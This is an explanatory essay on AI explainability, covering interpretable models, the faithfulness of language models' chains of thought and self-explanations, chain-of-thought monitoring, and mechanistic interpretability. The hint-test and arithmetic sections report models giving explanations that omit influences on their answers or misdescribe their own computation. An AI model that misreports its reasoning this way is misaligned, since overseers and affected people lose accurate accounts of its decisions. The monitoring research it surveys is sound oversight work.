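| Applicant has | Decision |
|---|---|
| job and guarantor | approved |
| house only | approved |
| job and house | refused |
| guarantor only | refused |

The two approved applicants have one job, one guarantor and one house between them, and so do the two refused applicants. Any points system would therefore give both pairs the same total, but to match the decisions, it would have to give the approved pair a higher total than the refused pair.

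A regulator who counted end points would reject the first rule, and one who insisted on points systems would reject the second, although most people could learn either rule in a minute. Räz still thinks we can say clearly what makes a particular kind of model interpretable, even without a definition that covers every kind. We still have to test whether a given audience can use the model, as the apartment formula with eight inputs showed.

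### Labels, and what to tell a layperson

Explainers will keep using idealizations when they have no readable replacement. Räz accepts this as standard practice in science and asks that people at least label their idealizations, but he warns that the labels tend to get lost. For example, mathematicians have shown that training doesn't get stuck on poor solutions in certain very simple networks. This result explains how training could succeed in larger networks, but not that it does succeed for this reason. The original paper may state this limit, but later papers may cite the result as the actual explanation.

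A loan applicant learns little from an explanation labelled only "simplified". Räz argues that lay people can be misled if they don't know how a simplified explanation departs from the full one, and overloaded if they do. For a form with thirty yes-or-no entries, a summary that disagrees with the model on 5% of possible applications is wrong about more than 53 million of them, too many for anyone to read. The bank could print the 5% figure instead, which is short and true, but applicants wouldn't know whether the summary was wrong about them.

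Räz suggests an expert who explains only the differences that matter to a particular person. This would solve the problem, but few lenders would accept the cost for every letter. A program could do some of the expert's work by running both the model and the summary on the applicant's form and on the thirty forms that differ from it by one entry, for a total of 31 comparisons. The letter would then only need to include the disagreements, for example, "According to our summary, a guarantor usually helps, but one would not have helped you."

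A program that checks thirty small changes gives enough information to applicants who want to know how to get the loan, but not to someone who suspects that the bank should be using a different model. Räz thinks it is better to give people an idea of how complex the best available explanation is, and of what nobody yet knows, than to offer a simplified account that is merely easy to grasp. A bank could begin by telling applicants which question its letter answers and which it doesn't.

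## Language models that explain their own answers, 2022 to 2026

A lender can also give an application to a language model, a program trained to continue text, and ask for a decision and the reasons for it. The model then writes the explanation itself, in ordinary English, without LIME or any other separate method. It can write steps of reasoning before its answer, which is called a chain of thought, or give the answer first and the reasons afterwards, which is called a post hoc self-explanation.

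*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of a chain of thought. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, the model writes that the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm. Developers have used chains of thought widely since 2022, mainly because they often make the answers more accurate.

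Both kinds of text are easy to grasp because models learn from what people have written, including the reasons people give for their decisions. But a model can learn to write such reasons without learning to describe its own computation. It computes each new word from the text so far, so if a bank employee typed in a refusal as though the model had written it, the model would explain that refusal the same way it would explain its own.

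### Why reading an explanation isn't enough

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separated two standards that researchers had often confused. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. They thought that a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case, for example if a judge relied on such an explanation of a program's prediction that a defendant would reoffend.

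Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need one. Better decisions don't prove faithfulness either. They imagined a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

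They also expected every method to be unfaithful for some inputs, because an approximation loses information. So they wanted researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness, perhaps separately for each task or group of similar inputs. To do this, researchers need to know something about the model that they can compare with the explanation.

### The hint test

Researchers can create a known influence on the model by adding a hint to a question. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set out the usual procedure:

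1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C".
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the hint appears in the model's explanation as something that influenced the answer.

If the model answers B without the hint and C with it, the hint presumably changed the answer. An explanation that gives only other reasons for C omits the hint's influence.

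Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023. They reordered the options in the worked examples before each question so the correct one was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The chains of thought justified the wrong answers in detail but never mentioned the order of the options.

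In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested newer reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. They also describe a trigonometry problem given with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that used invented arithmetic to reach 4.

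In a study of over 9,000 test cases, *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2025) also found that models systematically underreport hints. But the rates vary widely between models. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* uses a combined score for how well a reader could monitor a model from its text. With the professor's hint, the reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 81.7%, while Qwen 2.5 72B, which isn't a reasoning model, scored 43.9%.

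The test can make models look worse than they are, because some answers would have changed anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model switches to the hinted option on 12% of questions, but would have switched to it on 3% if asked again without the hint. The hint then caused about three quarters of the switches. If a quarter of all the explanations mention the hint, the rate among the switches it caused could be as high as one in three. This correction is too small to account for the poor results of the models that Yanda Chen and colleagues tested, unless chance caused a much larger share of the switches.

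### Predicting a model's other answers

A hint test covers only the influence that the researchers planted. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested more broadly by asking whether people could use an explanation to predict the model's answers to other questions.

In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca, and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. The explanation was factually correct about Morocco, but it would mislead a reader about GPT-4. The reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly isn't hard to find.

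For each explanation, Chen and colleagues had language models write several related questions. Human annotators then decided whether the explanation implied an answer to each one, using their own general knowledge to fill any gaps. Precision is the share of these implied answers that match what the model really outputs:

precision = (implied answers that match the model's) / (all implied answers)

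If an explanation implies answers to six questions and the model gives five of those answers, the explanation's precision is 5/6. Chen and colleagues also measured generality, which is how varied those questions are. "Humans do not eat meat" would let a reader predict answers to a wider range of questions than "Muslims do not eat pork".

On yes-or-no questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Chains of thought did little better than explanations written after the answer. To check their method, Chen and colleagues also had a model explain the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the ordinary explanations contained some information about the model. Part of the 80% may still come from the annotators' general knowledge, since both people and models tend to answer easy questions correctly.

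Chen and colleagues found no correlation between precision and plausibility, which they measured by having people rate how factually correct and coherent the explanations were. Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore not make those explanations any better for predicting what the models will do.

An explanation with low precision may still be true of the answer it came with. GPT-4 may have relied on the fact about pork when answering about the sandwich and ignored it when answering about the pork belly. In that case, someone who asked only about the sandwich got a true reason, but the same explanation would mislead a regulator who wants to know how the model treats such questions in general.

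### The argument that chain of thought is not explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that nobody should treat a chain of thought as a sufficient explanation without further checks, but many researchers do. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using the technique presented it as a way to interpret a model, including 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems and 16 of 42 on medicine.

Under one definition, a faithful chain of thought must meet three conditions. The steps must be sound reasoning. The answer must depend on them, so a step is irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite would leave the answer unchanged. And the steps must include all the relevant causes of the answer, though they needn't correspond one-to-one to the model's internal computation.

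The hint experiments suggest that chains of thought often fail the last requirement. Barez and colleagues also collect cases in which the written steps can't have produced the answer. A model may write that the third side of a triangle is 16 cm, then use the correct 13 cm without comment and get the right perimeter, 30 cm. Following the written steps would give 33 cm. In other cases, a model makes nonsensical leaps in competition mathematics but still reaches the correct solution, or adds two numbers in one way and describes another. Barez and colleagues attribute such mismatches partly to the fact that these networks run many processes in parallel, while a text presents one step after another.

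Barez and colleagues' definition of faithfulness is too demanding because it requires the model's reasoning to be sound. Suppose a model refuses an applicant because of a bad inference, and its chain of thought contains exactly that inference. The applicant has a true account of a poor decision, but under this definition the account is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition works better here because it separates explaining a decision from justifying it.

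The requirement that the answer depend on each step also has exceptions. If a lender refuses anyone with a default and an applicant has two, removing either one from the reasoning doesn't change the refusal, although both were grounds for it. These problems with the definition don't weaken the evidence from hints and silent corrections.

### Whether the missing hint is only an omission

Zaman and Srivastava reply that a text that omits a hint that influenced the answer may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because any short text has to leave out most of what happens in a network. In the terms used earlier, they regard the omission as abstraction rather than falsehood.

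They ran the hint test on three small models and found, as others had, that at least 80% of the explanations omitted the hint. Then they drew 128 responses to each question and estimated how likely the hint was to appear in at least one of k explanations. If each explanation includes it with probability p, this is

faithful@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With the professor's hint, the figure for Gemma 3 4B came close to 0.9 at k = 16, while the figures for the two Llama models stayed below 0.5. When Zaman and Srivastava instead marked the suggested answer with black squares or put it in a block of metadata, taking more samples hardly raised the figure. They interpret the rise with the professor's hint as a sign of incompleteness and the flat results as a sign of genuine unfaithfulness.

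But the formula gives a high value even when each text rarely includes the hint. With p = 0.13, the value is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. An applicant gets one letter, not sixteen, so a reason that appears in about one letter in eight doesn't help most applicants.

Whether the omission matters also depends on the question. Someone who asks why the model answered C rather than B needs to know about the hint, because without it the model would have answered B. If an explanation gives only other reasons for C, readers will probably assume that those reasons made the difference, so leaving out the hint is worse than leaving out one of a thousand minor influences.

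Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether the texts that left out the hint affected the answers, by replacing each text with three dots. With the professor's hint, the answer changed in about 20 to 40% of these cases for the smallest Llama model, and mostly in under 20% for the others. In a further analysis, they found that such texts can carry part of the hint's influence. These results are good reasons not to dismiss a chain of thought as irrelevant to the answer. But a hint could influence the answer by leading the model to write a slanted argument for C, and that argument would still mislead a reader about why the model chose C.

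### When a model needs to write its reasoning down

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, offers a stronger reply. Its *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* treats the chain of thought as a tool, like the scrap paper a person uses for long division, rather than as a report on the model's reasoning. If a task is too hard for the model to do without a chain of thought, some of the work has to appear there.

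The professor's hint is so easy to use that models can pick up the suggested answer without writing anything down, so there is little reason to expect the hint to appear in the text. METR therefore wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and combined them with mathematics questions that the models couldn't otherwise solve. The answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses unlikely.

In one clue, two colleagues email each other about a puzzle in which a donkey eats 3 inches of a piece of pasta and 8 inches remain. They add that the answer to the real question is the original length plus 4. A model has to work out that 3 + 8 = 11 and 11 + 4 = 15 before it can use the clue.

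METR used two standards of faithfulness. The strict one requires the model's text to acknowledge the clue, while the relaxed one requires only that the text include every major step of working the clue out. If the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that it saw the multiplication in a dream before adding 16 and 7, the text meets only the relaxed standard.

Models often failed the strict standard, even on complex clues. But among 21,272 responses that used clues too complex for the model to work out without writing out its reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed standard. METR also asked OpenAI's o3 model to judge from the chain of thought whether a response had used a clue, without showing it the clue. o3 identified 99.3% of the responses that had used one and 96.2% of those that hadn't.

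This is strong evidence that an unfaithful text can still be informative, but METR had to use a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues reliably. A detector with these error rates would also raise mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. If 100 of 100,000 responses used a forbidden clue, the detector would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 3,800 others.

METR's argument is also much less useful to a loan applicant than to a developer who fears complicated sabotage. A model could mark an applicant down for their name or postcode without mentioning it in its chain of thought. Simple influences like these would matter most to the applicant, and a chain of thought is most likely to omit them.

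Chains of thought may not stay as informative as they were in 2025. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

### Training a model to describe its activations

Researchers have also tried to train models to describe their own computation. At each stage of its calculation, a model uses long lists of numbers, called activations, to represent the text so far. In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder, which puts an activation into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes how it works.

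The developers adapt two copies of the model. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a short English description. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recover the original numbers. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, measured by

score = 1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error of always guessing the average activation)

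where both errors are mean squared distances. For three Claude models the score was about 0.6 to 0.8. A score of 0.7 means that the reconstruction's error is 30% of what constant guessing would give.

Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify an activation without truthfully explaining what it does. For example, the verbalizer might describe an activation as both a response to apologetic words such as "sorry" and the model's decision to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the first part. Replacing the second part with a false account of the activation's purpose would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstructed numbers. Because the training signal doesn't measure whether the account is true, it does little to make the account accurate.

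Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own results support this. They removed claims about the input text from the descriptions one at a time. On average, removing a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but removing a false claim on a related subject also did more harm than removing an unrelated false claim. The rate of invented details didn't fall during training. They didn't test claims about the model's own reasoning in this way, and they concede that such claims are harder to check.

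The descriptions have still proved useful. Some described early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 as treating an English-speaking user as Russian, and the developers traced the problem to faulty training data. In another test, an automated auditor used them to find the cause of a hidden flaw in a model without seeing the model's training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and testing any hypothesis by other means, much as Boge and Mosig recommend for scientific explanations. Šekrst and Geld accept this advice but point out that independent tests are hardest to find for a model's hidden aims or its suspicion that it is being tested, which are among the things developers most want to detect.

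### What a model is able to put into words

A model may not be able to describe everything that influences its output. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part that it can describe. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they found the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to output that word now or later. To do this, they averaged the effect of small changes over a thousand texts:

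J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is an activation partway through the network, and h_final is an activation in the last layer, at the same point in the text or later. Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's usual final step gives a list of words the model is disposed to output.

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" appeared on this list before the model answered. When they replaced the soccer pattern with an equally strong rugby pattern, the model answered "Rugby", so its answer depended on the pattern.

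They then split the model's representation of each concept into a part made up of these word patterns and a remainder. The word patterns accounted for only about 6 to 7% of the variation in the representation, but swapping them put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. When they also kept the remainder from changing the word patterns later in the computation, the remainder's effect fell to zero.

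Much of what a model does bypasses these patterns. In another experiment, described in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the "Spanish" pattern for "French". Claude then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Claude's answer about the language therefore misreported what governed its own writing.

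Other results are more encouraging for self-explanation. When the researchers removed the most active word patterns throughout the text, the model still wrote fluently, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero. If complex reasoning depends on concepts that a model can put into words, a truthful account of it is at least possible. Still, the sport experiment tests whether a model can name an active concept, which is easier than correctly stating why it gave an answer. The method also covers only concepts that correspond to single units of the model's vocabulary, so the limits of what a model can report may differ from what the method suggests.

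Gurnee and colleagues also trained a model to express ethical principles when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved less dishonestly in the tasks themselves, although they hadn't trained its behaviour there. Such training may make a model's stated reasons truer by bringing its conduct closer to them, even if the model has become no better at observing itself.

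### How far human reports of reasons are comparable

People also give reasons that don't match what influenced them. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In Šekrst and Geld's summary of this view, people may instead base their explanations on the context and on general beliefs about how decisions are made.

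In a 2005 experiment, Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces. On some trials, they secretly swapped the chosen face for the other before asking people to explain their choice. Many participants didn't notice and explained a choice they had never made. A language model does something similar when it explains an answer that someone else typed in for it. But people don't always invent their reasons from nothing. Rebouillat and colleagues found in 2021 that participants' reports drew on both internal evidence about the decision and misleading feedback, and the feedback mattered more when the internal evidence was weak.

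The comparison between people and language models fails in an important way. Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had compared individual people's reports with effects measured across groups. Something can influence a group on average without influencing every member, so a person who denies its influence may be right. Researchers can largely avoid this problem with a language model, because they can run the same model on the same question with and without a hint, as often as they like, and earlier runs don't affect later ones. They can't do this with a person, who would remember the earlier trials.

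The other difference is that a chain of thought comes before the answer and becomes part of the text the model uses to compute it. In a 2011 analysis of 94 studies, Fox and colleagues detected no average effect on accuracy when people simply voiced their thoughts, though asking them to describe or explain their thinking did change their performance. But writing out the steps can determine whether a language model solves a problem. Nisbett and Wilson's findings are therefore a better guide to explanations that a model writes after its answer than to a chain of thought that it needs to reach one.

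## Explanations taken from a model's internal computation, 2020 to 2026

Researchers can look for a model's reasons inside the network instead of asking the model for them. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find the internal parts that produce an output and work out what each one does. A group of parts that work together is called a circuit, a term that Chris Olah and colleagues helped to establish with a 2020 article on image-recognition networks. To test whether a part matters, researchers change it or switch it off (ablation) and check whether the output changes as expected.

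### A network that adds by going round a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a small network that adds numbers modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours. When a sum passes 112 it starts again from 0, so 50 + 80 gives 130 − 113 = 17. The network had more than 200,000 parameters and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Nobody gave it a method. Nanda and colleagues found that it had learned this one:

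1. It turns each number into an angle, which it stores as a sine and a cosine. In one version each unit is 14/113 of a full circle, or about 44.6 degrees.
2. It combines the sines and cosines of the two numbers to get those of their sum. For the cosine this uses the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), where w is the angle for one unit.
3. For every possible answer c, it turns back by c and computes cos(w(a + b − c)). For the right answer, only complete turns remain, so the cosine is 1.
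4. It does this with five different values of w, adds up the results and outputs the answer with the highest total.

One value of w wouldn't be enough to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones. When w is 44.6 degrees, 17, the right answer to 50 + 80, scores 1, but the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998, because it is eight units away and eight steps of 44.6 degrees make almost a full turn. If the scores for all five values of w are added with equal weight, 17 scores 5 and 25 scores about 1.4.

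Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this account. The activity of 433 of the 512 neurons in the network's hidden layer closely followed a simple formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing that activity with the formula left the network's accuracy unchanged. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the network's loss (the measure of error that training reduces), while removing everything except those five cut the loss by 70%. When they blocked the part of the signal that carries the sines and cosines, the network did worse than guessing.

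The ablations are much better evidence than a match between outputs, because they test the steps between input and output. "It adds the numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by 113" also predicts the network's outputs, and is far shorter, but it doesn't describe how the network computes them.

Even this account is slightly idealized. It explains about 95% of the variation in the network's output scores, and 79 neurons fit the formula less well. The cleaned-up version also had a lower loss than the real network, so the account describes a method that the network carries out somewhat imperfectly. Still, someone who knows a little trigonometry can understand the account and use it to predict what happens when a part is removed.

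Nanda and colleagues also tracked the five frequencies during training to understand how the network learned. The network first memorised its examples, then suddenly started getting new sums right after roughly 10,000 passes through them. They found that the circuit had been forming gradually since about pass 1,400, and that the sudden improvement came while training was removing the memorised answers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the case to show that mechanistic interpretability can help explain how a network learns as well as what it ends up doing.

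The success took a lot of manual work on one very small network with one task. It may not hold even for other networks that do the same sums, because training settings can change which circuit a network learns, according to earlier research reviewed in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025).

Networks also learn modular multiplication, but researchers who looked for a similar pattern of frequencies didn't find a clear one, so these networks seemed to use a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (June 2026) attributes this to the researchers' mathematical tool, which suits addition. With a tool designed for multiplication, the pattern is simple, because the network turns multiplication into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴. Adding the exponents gives 3⁶, which is 1, and 2 × 4 = 8 is also 1 modulo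 7. A network can therefore look incomprehensible even when a short and true explanation exists, because researchers are using the wrong concepts.

### How an attribution graph is made

Language models are much harder to take apart. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the steps leading to one output on one prompt. One of their prompts was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completed with "DAG". They make a graph as follows:

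1. They train a replacement for the model's neurons. It consists of millions of artificial units called features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature often corresponds to something a person can name, such as the word "digital".
2. They correct the replacement for the one prompt they are studying. Wherever its results differ from the original model's, they add an error term that makes up the difference. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how it moves information between words, and hold them fixed.
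3. They draw a graph whose nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. An arrow's weight is the source's activity multiplied by the strength of the connection, so the arrows entering a feature add up to its total input.
4. They prune the graph, which can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, by removing whatever has little influence on the output.
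5. They label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. Three features responded to "Digital" in different contexts, but all that mattered here was that the word begins with D, so they became one box.
6. They suppress or strengthen a group in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

The first step resembles LIME, which balances a surrogate's errors against its complexity. Here too, training minimises a sum of two terms:

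loss = Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + penalty for active features

where y is what a layer of neurons in the original model produces and ŷ is the replacement's version of it. The important difference is that LIME copies only the final output, while this method copies the result of every layer. That makes it harder, though not impossible, for the replacement to reach the right answer in the wrong way.

Without the error terms, the replacement model only roughly matches the original. The largest replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases, because Ameisen and colleagues had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident. Adding the error terms makes the match exact, but only because they supply whatever the replacement misses. Ameisen and colleagues point out that an exact match doesn't guarantee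 that the two models work in the same way.

A companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model at the time. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". The graph had a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so it did use the intermediate step.

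Lindsey and colleagues found that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. That share is a rough estimate based on the researchers' own sense of understanding, a feeling Hempel and Trout would have distrusted. The California experiment is better evidence because the model could have given a different answer.

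### How the model adds 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=". It answered 95, and the graph contained three main parallel routes. One used only the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated a feature for that combination, which favoured answers ending in 5. The other two estimated the size of the answer, one with low precision and one with moderate precision, and led to features for a sum of about 92. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

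To test this, they suppressed one group of features at a time. Suppressing the features for the final 9 or 6 shut down the last-digit route and left the estimates mostly intact. Suppressing the features for the rough size of either number weakened the estimates but did not affect the last-digit route. This is good evidence that the routes are separate.

The model's exact answers fit this explanation less neatly. Without the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, it should have answered 92 without the features for the final 9, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but it answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from such numbers. They have found pathways that affect the answer, but can't predict exactly what will happen when one is disrupted.

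When the researchers asked the model how it had got its answer, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. You add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, and add the carried one to 3 and 5 to get 9. This method correctly shows that 95 is right, but it is a false account of what the model did, because the graph contains estimates and a lookup of last digits instead of a carried one.

A person who believed the model's description would still pass a forward-simulation test on easy sums, because the method it described and the one it used both give the right result. The researchers could find the mistake only by looking inside the model. But the model described its method only after answering, so the case doesn't show that a calculation it writes out beforehand would be equally false.

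For arithmetic, the researchers could check each feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and they found several wrong labels. They had taken one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5" when it responded to the combination of 6 and 9. Similar mistakes would be much harder to find for a feature that seems to respond to harmful requests, because nobody can list every possible input.

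### What each simplification costs

The conflict between truth and graspability returns inside the method, and pruning lets us put numbers on it. Ameisen and colleagues use a completeness score, which is roughly the share of the influence on a graph's important nodes that comes from features still in the graph. Error terms and pruned nodes count against it. For one acronym prompt, they pruned the graph to four different sizes:

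| Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A person can study a 27-node diagram in one sitting, but it leaves out more than two fifths of the influence. The published diagrams are simpler still, with perhaps a dozen boxes. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how complete these diagrams are, because the diagrams omit necessary but dull parts, such as features for "this is a math problem".

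Pruning is a form of abstraction that only removes parts of the graph, so what remains can still be true. Other steps in building the graph distort the model. On a prompt about capital cities, an earlier type of replacement produced a chain of seven steps, all involving Copenhagen features. The newer type collapses these into features in the first layer, which makes the graph much easier to follow. But Copenhagen and Denmark features may reinforce each other from layer to layer in the model, and if so, the shorter graph misrepresents the order of events.

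Making the replacement more accurate can also make it harder to grasp. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some uses of the word. Larger replacements capture more of the original model, but their features are even more specific, so researchers have to group more of them by hand.

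Holding the attention patterns fixed can leave out what someone wants explained. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the model picked option B, 1945. According to the graph, it answered B because a feature for option B was active. The graph doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year, because that happened through attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs. These should help with such cases, though they also give the reader more to take in.

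Räz wants people to label their idealizations, and error nodes do this by marking where the replacement failed and showing how much each failure mattered. When someone asked the model for password-stealing software in scrambled capital letters, it refused, but nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes. A researcher can see at once that this graph doesn't explain the refusal. LIME users get no such warning unless someone also reports how well the surrogate fits.

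An error node marks where the replacement model's results differ from the original's, but it can't show when the replacement reached a correct result by a different mechanism. To check for different mechanisms, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both models. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short steps than for long chains. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (May 2025), which announced the method's release to other researchers, described the graphs as only partially revealing a model's steps.

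### Training models to have smaller circuits

Researchers at OpenAI tried changing the model instead of the explanation, an approach similar in spirit to Rudin's case for interpretable models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, so a person has fewer to trace.

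They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they deleted as many parts as they could, by freezing each at its average activity, while keeping the model's loss below a set limit. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance.

Gao and colleagues drew the complete circuit for matching quotation marks, which has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened, and another detects whether it is single or double. Much later in the network, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to locate the opening mark and copies the type from the second to produce a matching mark. The circuit could do the task almost perfectly with everything else frozen, and deleting only the circuit severely damaged the model's performance.

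A second circuit let Gao and colleagues make a risky prediction, of the kind Boge and Mosig ask for. This circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. In an invented example where each open bracket counts as 1 and everything else as 0, two open brackets among 10 items of text average 0.2, and one averages 0.1. But two among 40 average only 0.05, so the model should close a long nested list with one bracket, as if it were flat. When Gao and colleagues tried longer lists, the model did fail on them. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed, although nobody had analysed their circuits.

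In this case, people who grasped a true account could predict a mistake they hadn't yet seen. But Gao and colleagues explained only three circuits by hand. They chose circuits that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Some of the nodes also responded to other things in text outside the task.

Sparsity greatly reduces performance. At a fixed total size, a model with more zero weights is easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues couldn't yet keep circuits readable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the best models. They have also begun to train sparse models as interpretable stand-ins for ordinary ones, with preliminary results. This again raises the question of whether a stand-in works the same way as the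 original.

In July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reported that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model. The zero weights are also easy to explain, because they have no effect. But explaining a million weights one by one would produce something like Räz's complete history of a refusal, and someone would still have to work out how the weights function together.

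### Compression and mechanism

Philosophers have recently asked what kind of explanation this research aims for. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes explanations as compressions that help people understand. A phenomenon follows a pattern if someone can describe it more briefly than by listing every observation. Unlike a list of random numbers, the 12,769 sums modulo 113 follow a pattern, because one short rule gives them all. Friedman similarly argued that we understand more when we have fewer separate facts to accept. A zip file is also a compression, but people can't learn from reading it, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi count a compression as an explanation only if people can learn from it.

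They also argue that a trained network's internal structure already contains an explanation of its outputs, so researchers have something definite to get right. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the network's. For the sum of 36 and 59, the explanation about carrying the one is behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful.

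Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formal definition is weaker than this idea because it measures only how closely the results of an explanation's intermediate steps match the network's activity at each layer. A replacement model with error terms matches that activity perfectly on the one prompt it was built for, but Ameisen and colleagues say this doesn't guarantee the same mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi improve on their definition later in the paper by requiring the causal structure to match at each stage. Testing this means changing parts of the network and observing the effects.

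One definition of mechanistic interpretability sets four conditions. Explanations must concern the network itself rather than the larger software system around it, refer to things that are really there, trace causes step by step without gaps, and be falsifiable. Applied strictly, these conditions would exclude most attribution graphs, which have gaps at error nodes and group features for convenience. The conditions work better as a description of what researchers hope to achieve.

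Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends on who wants it and why. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can use a less precise account than someone who has to guarantee its behaviour.

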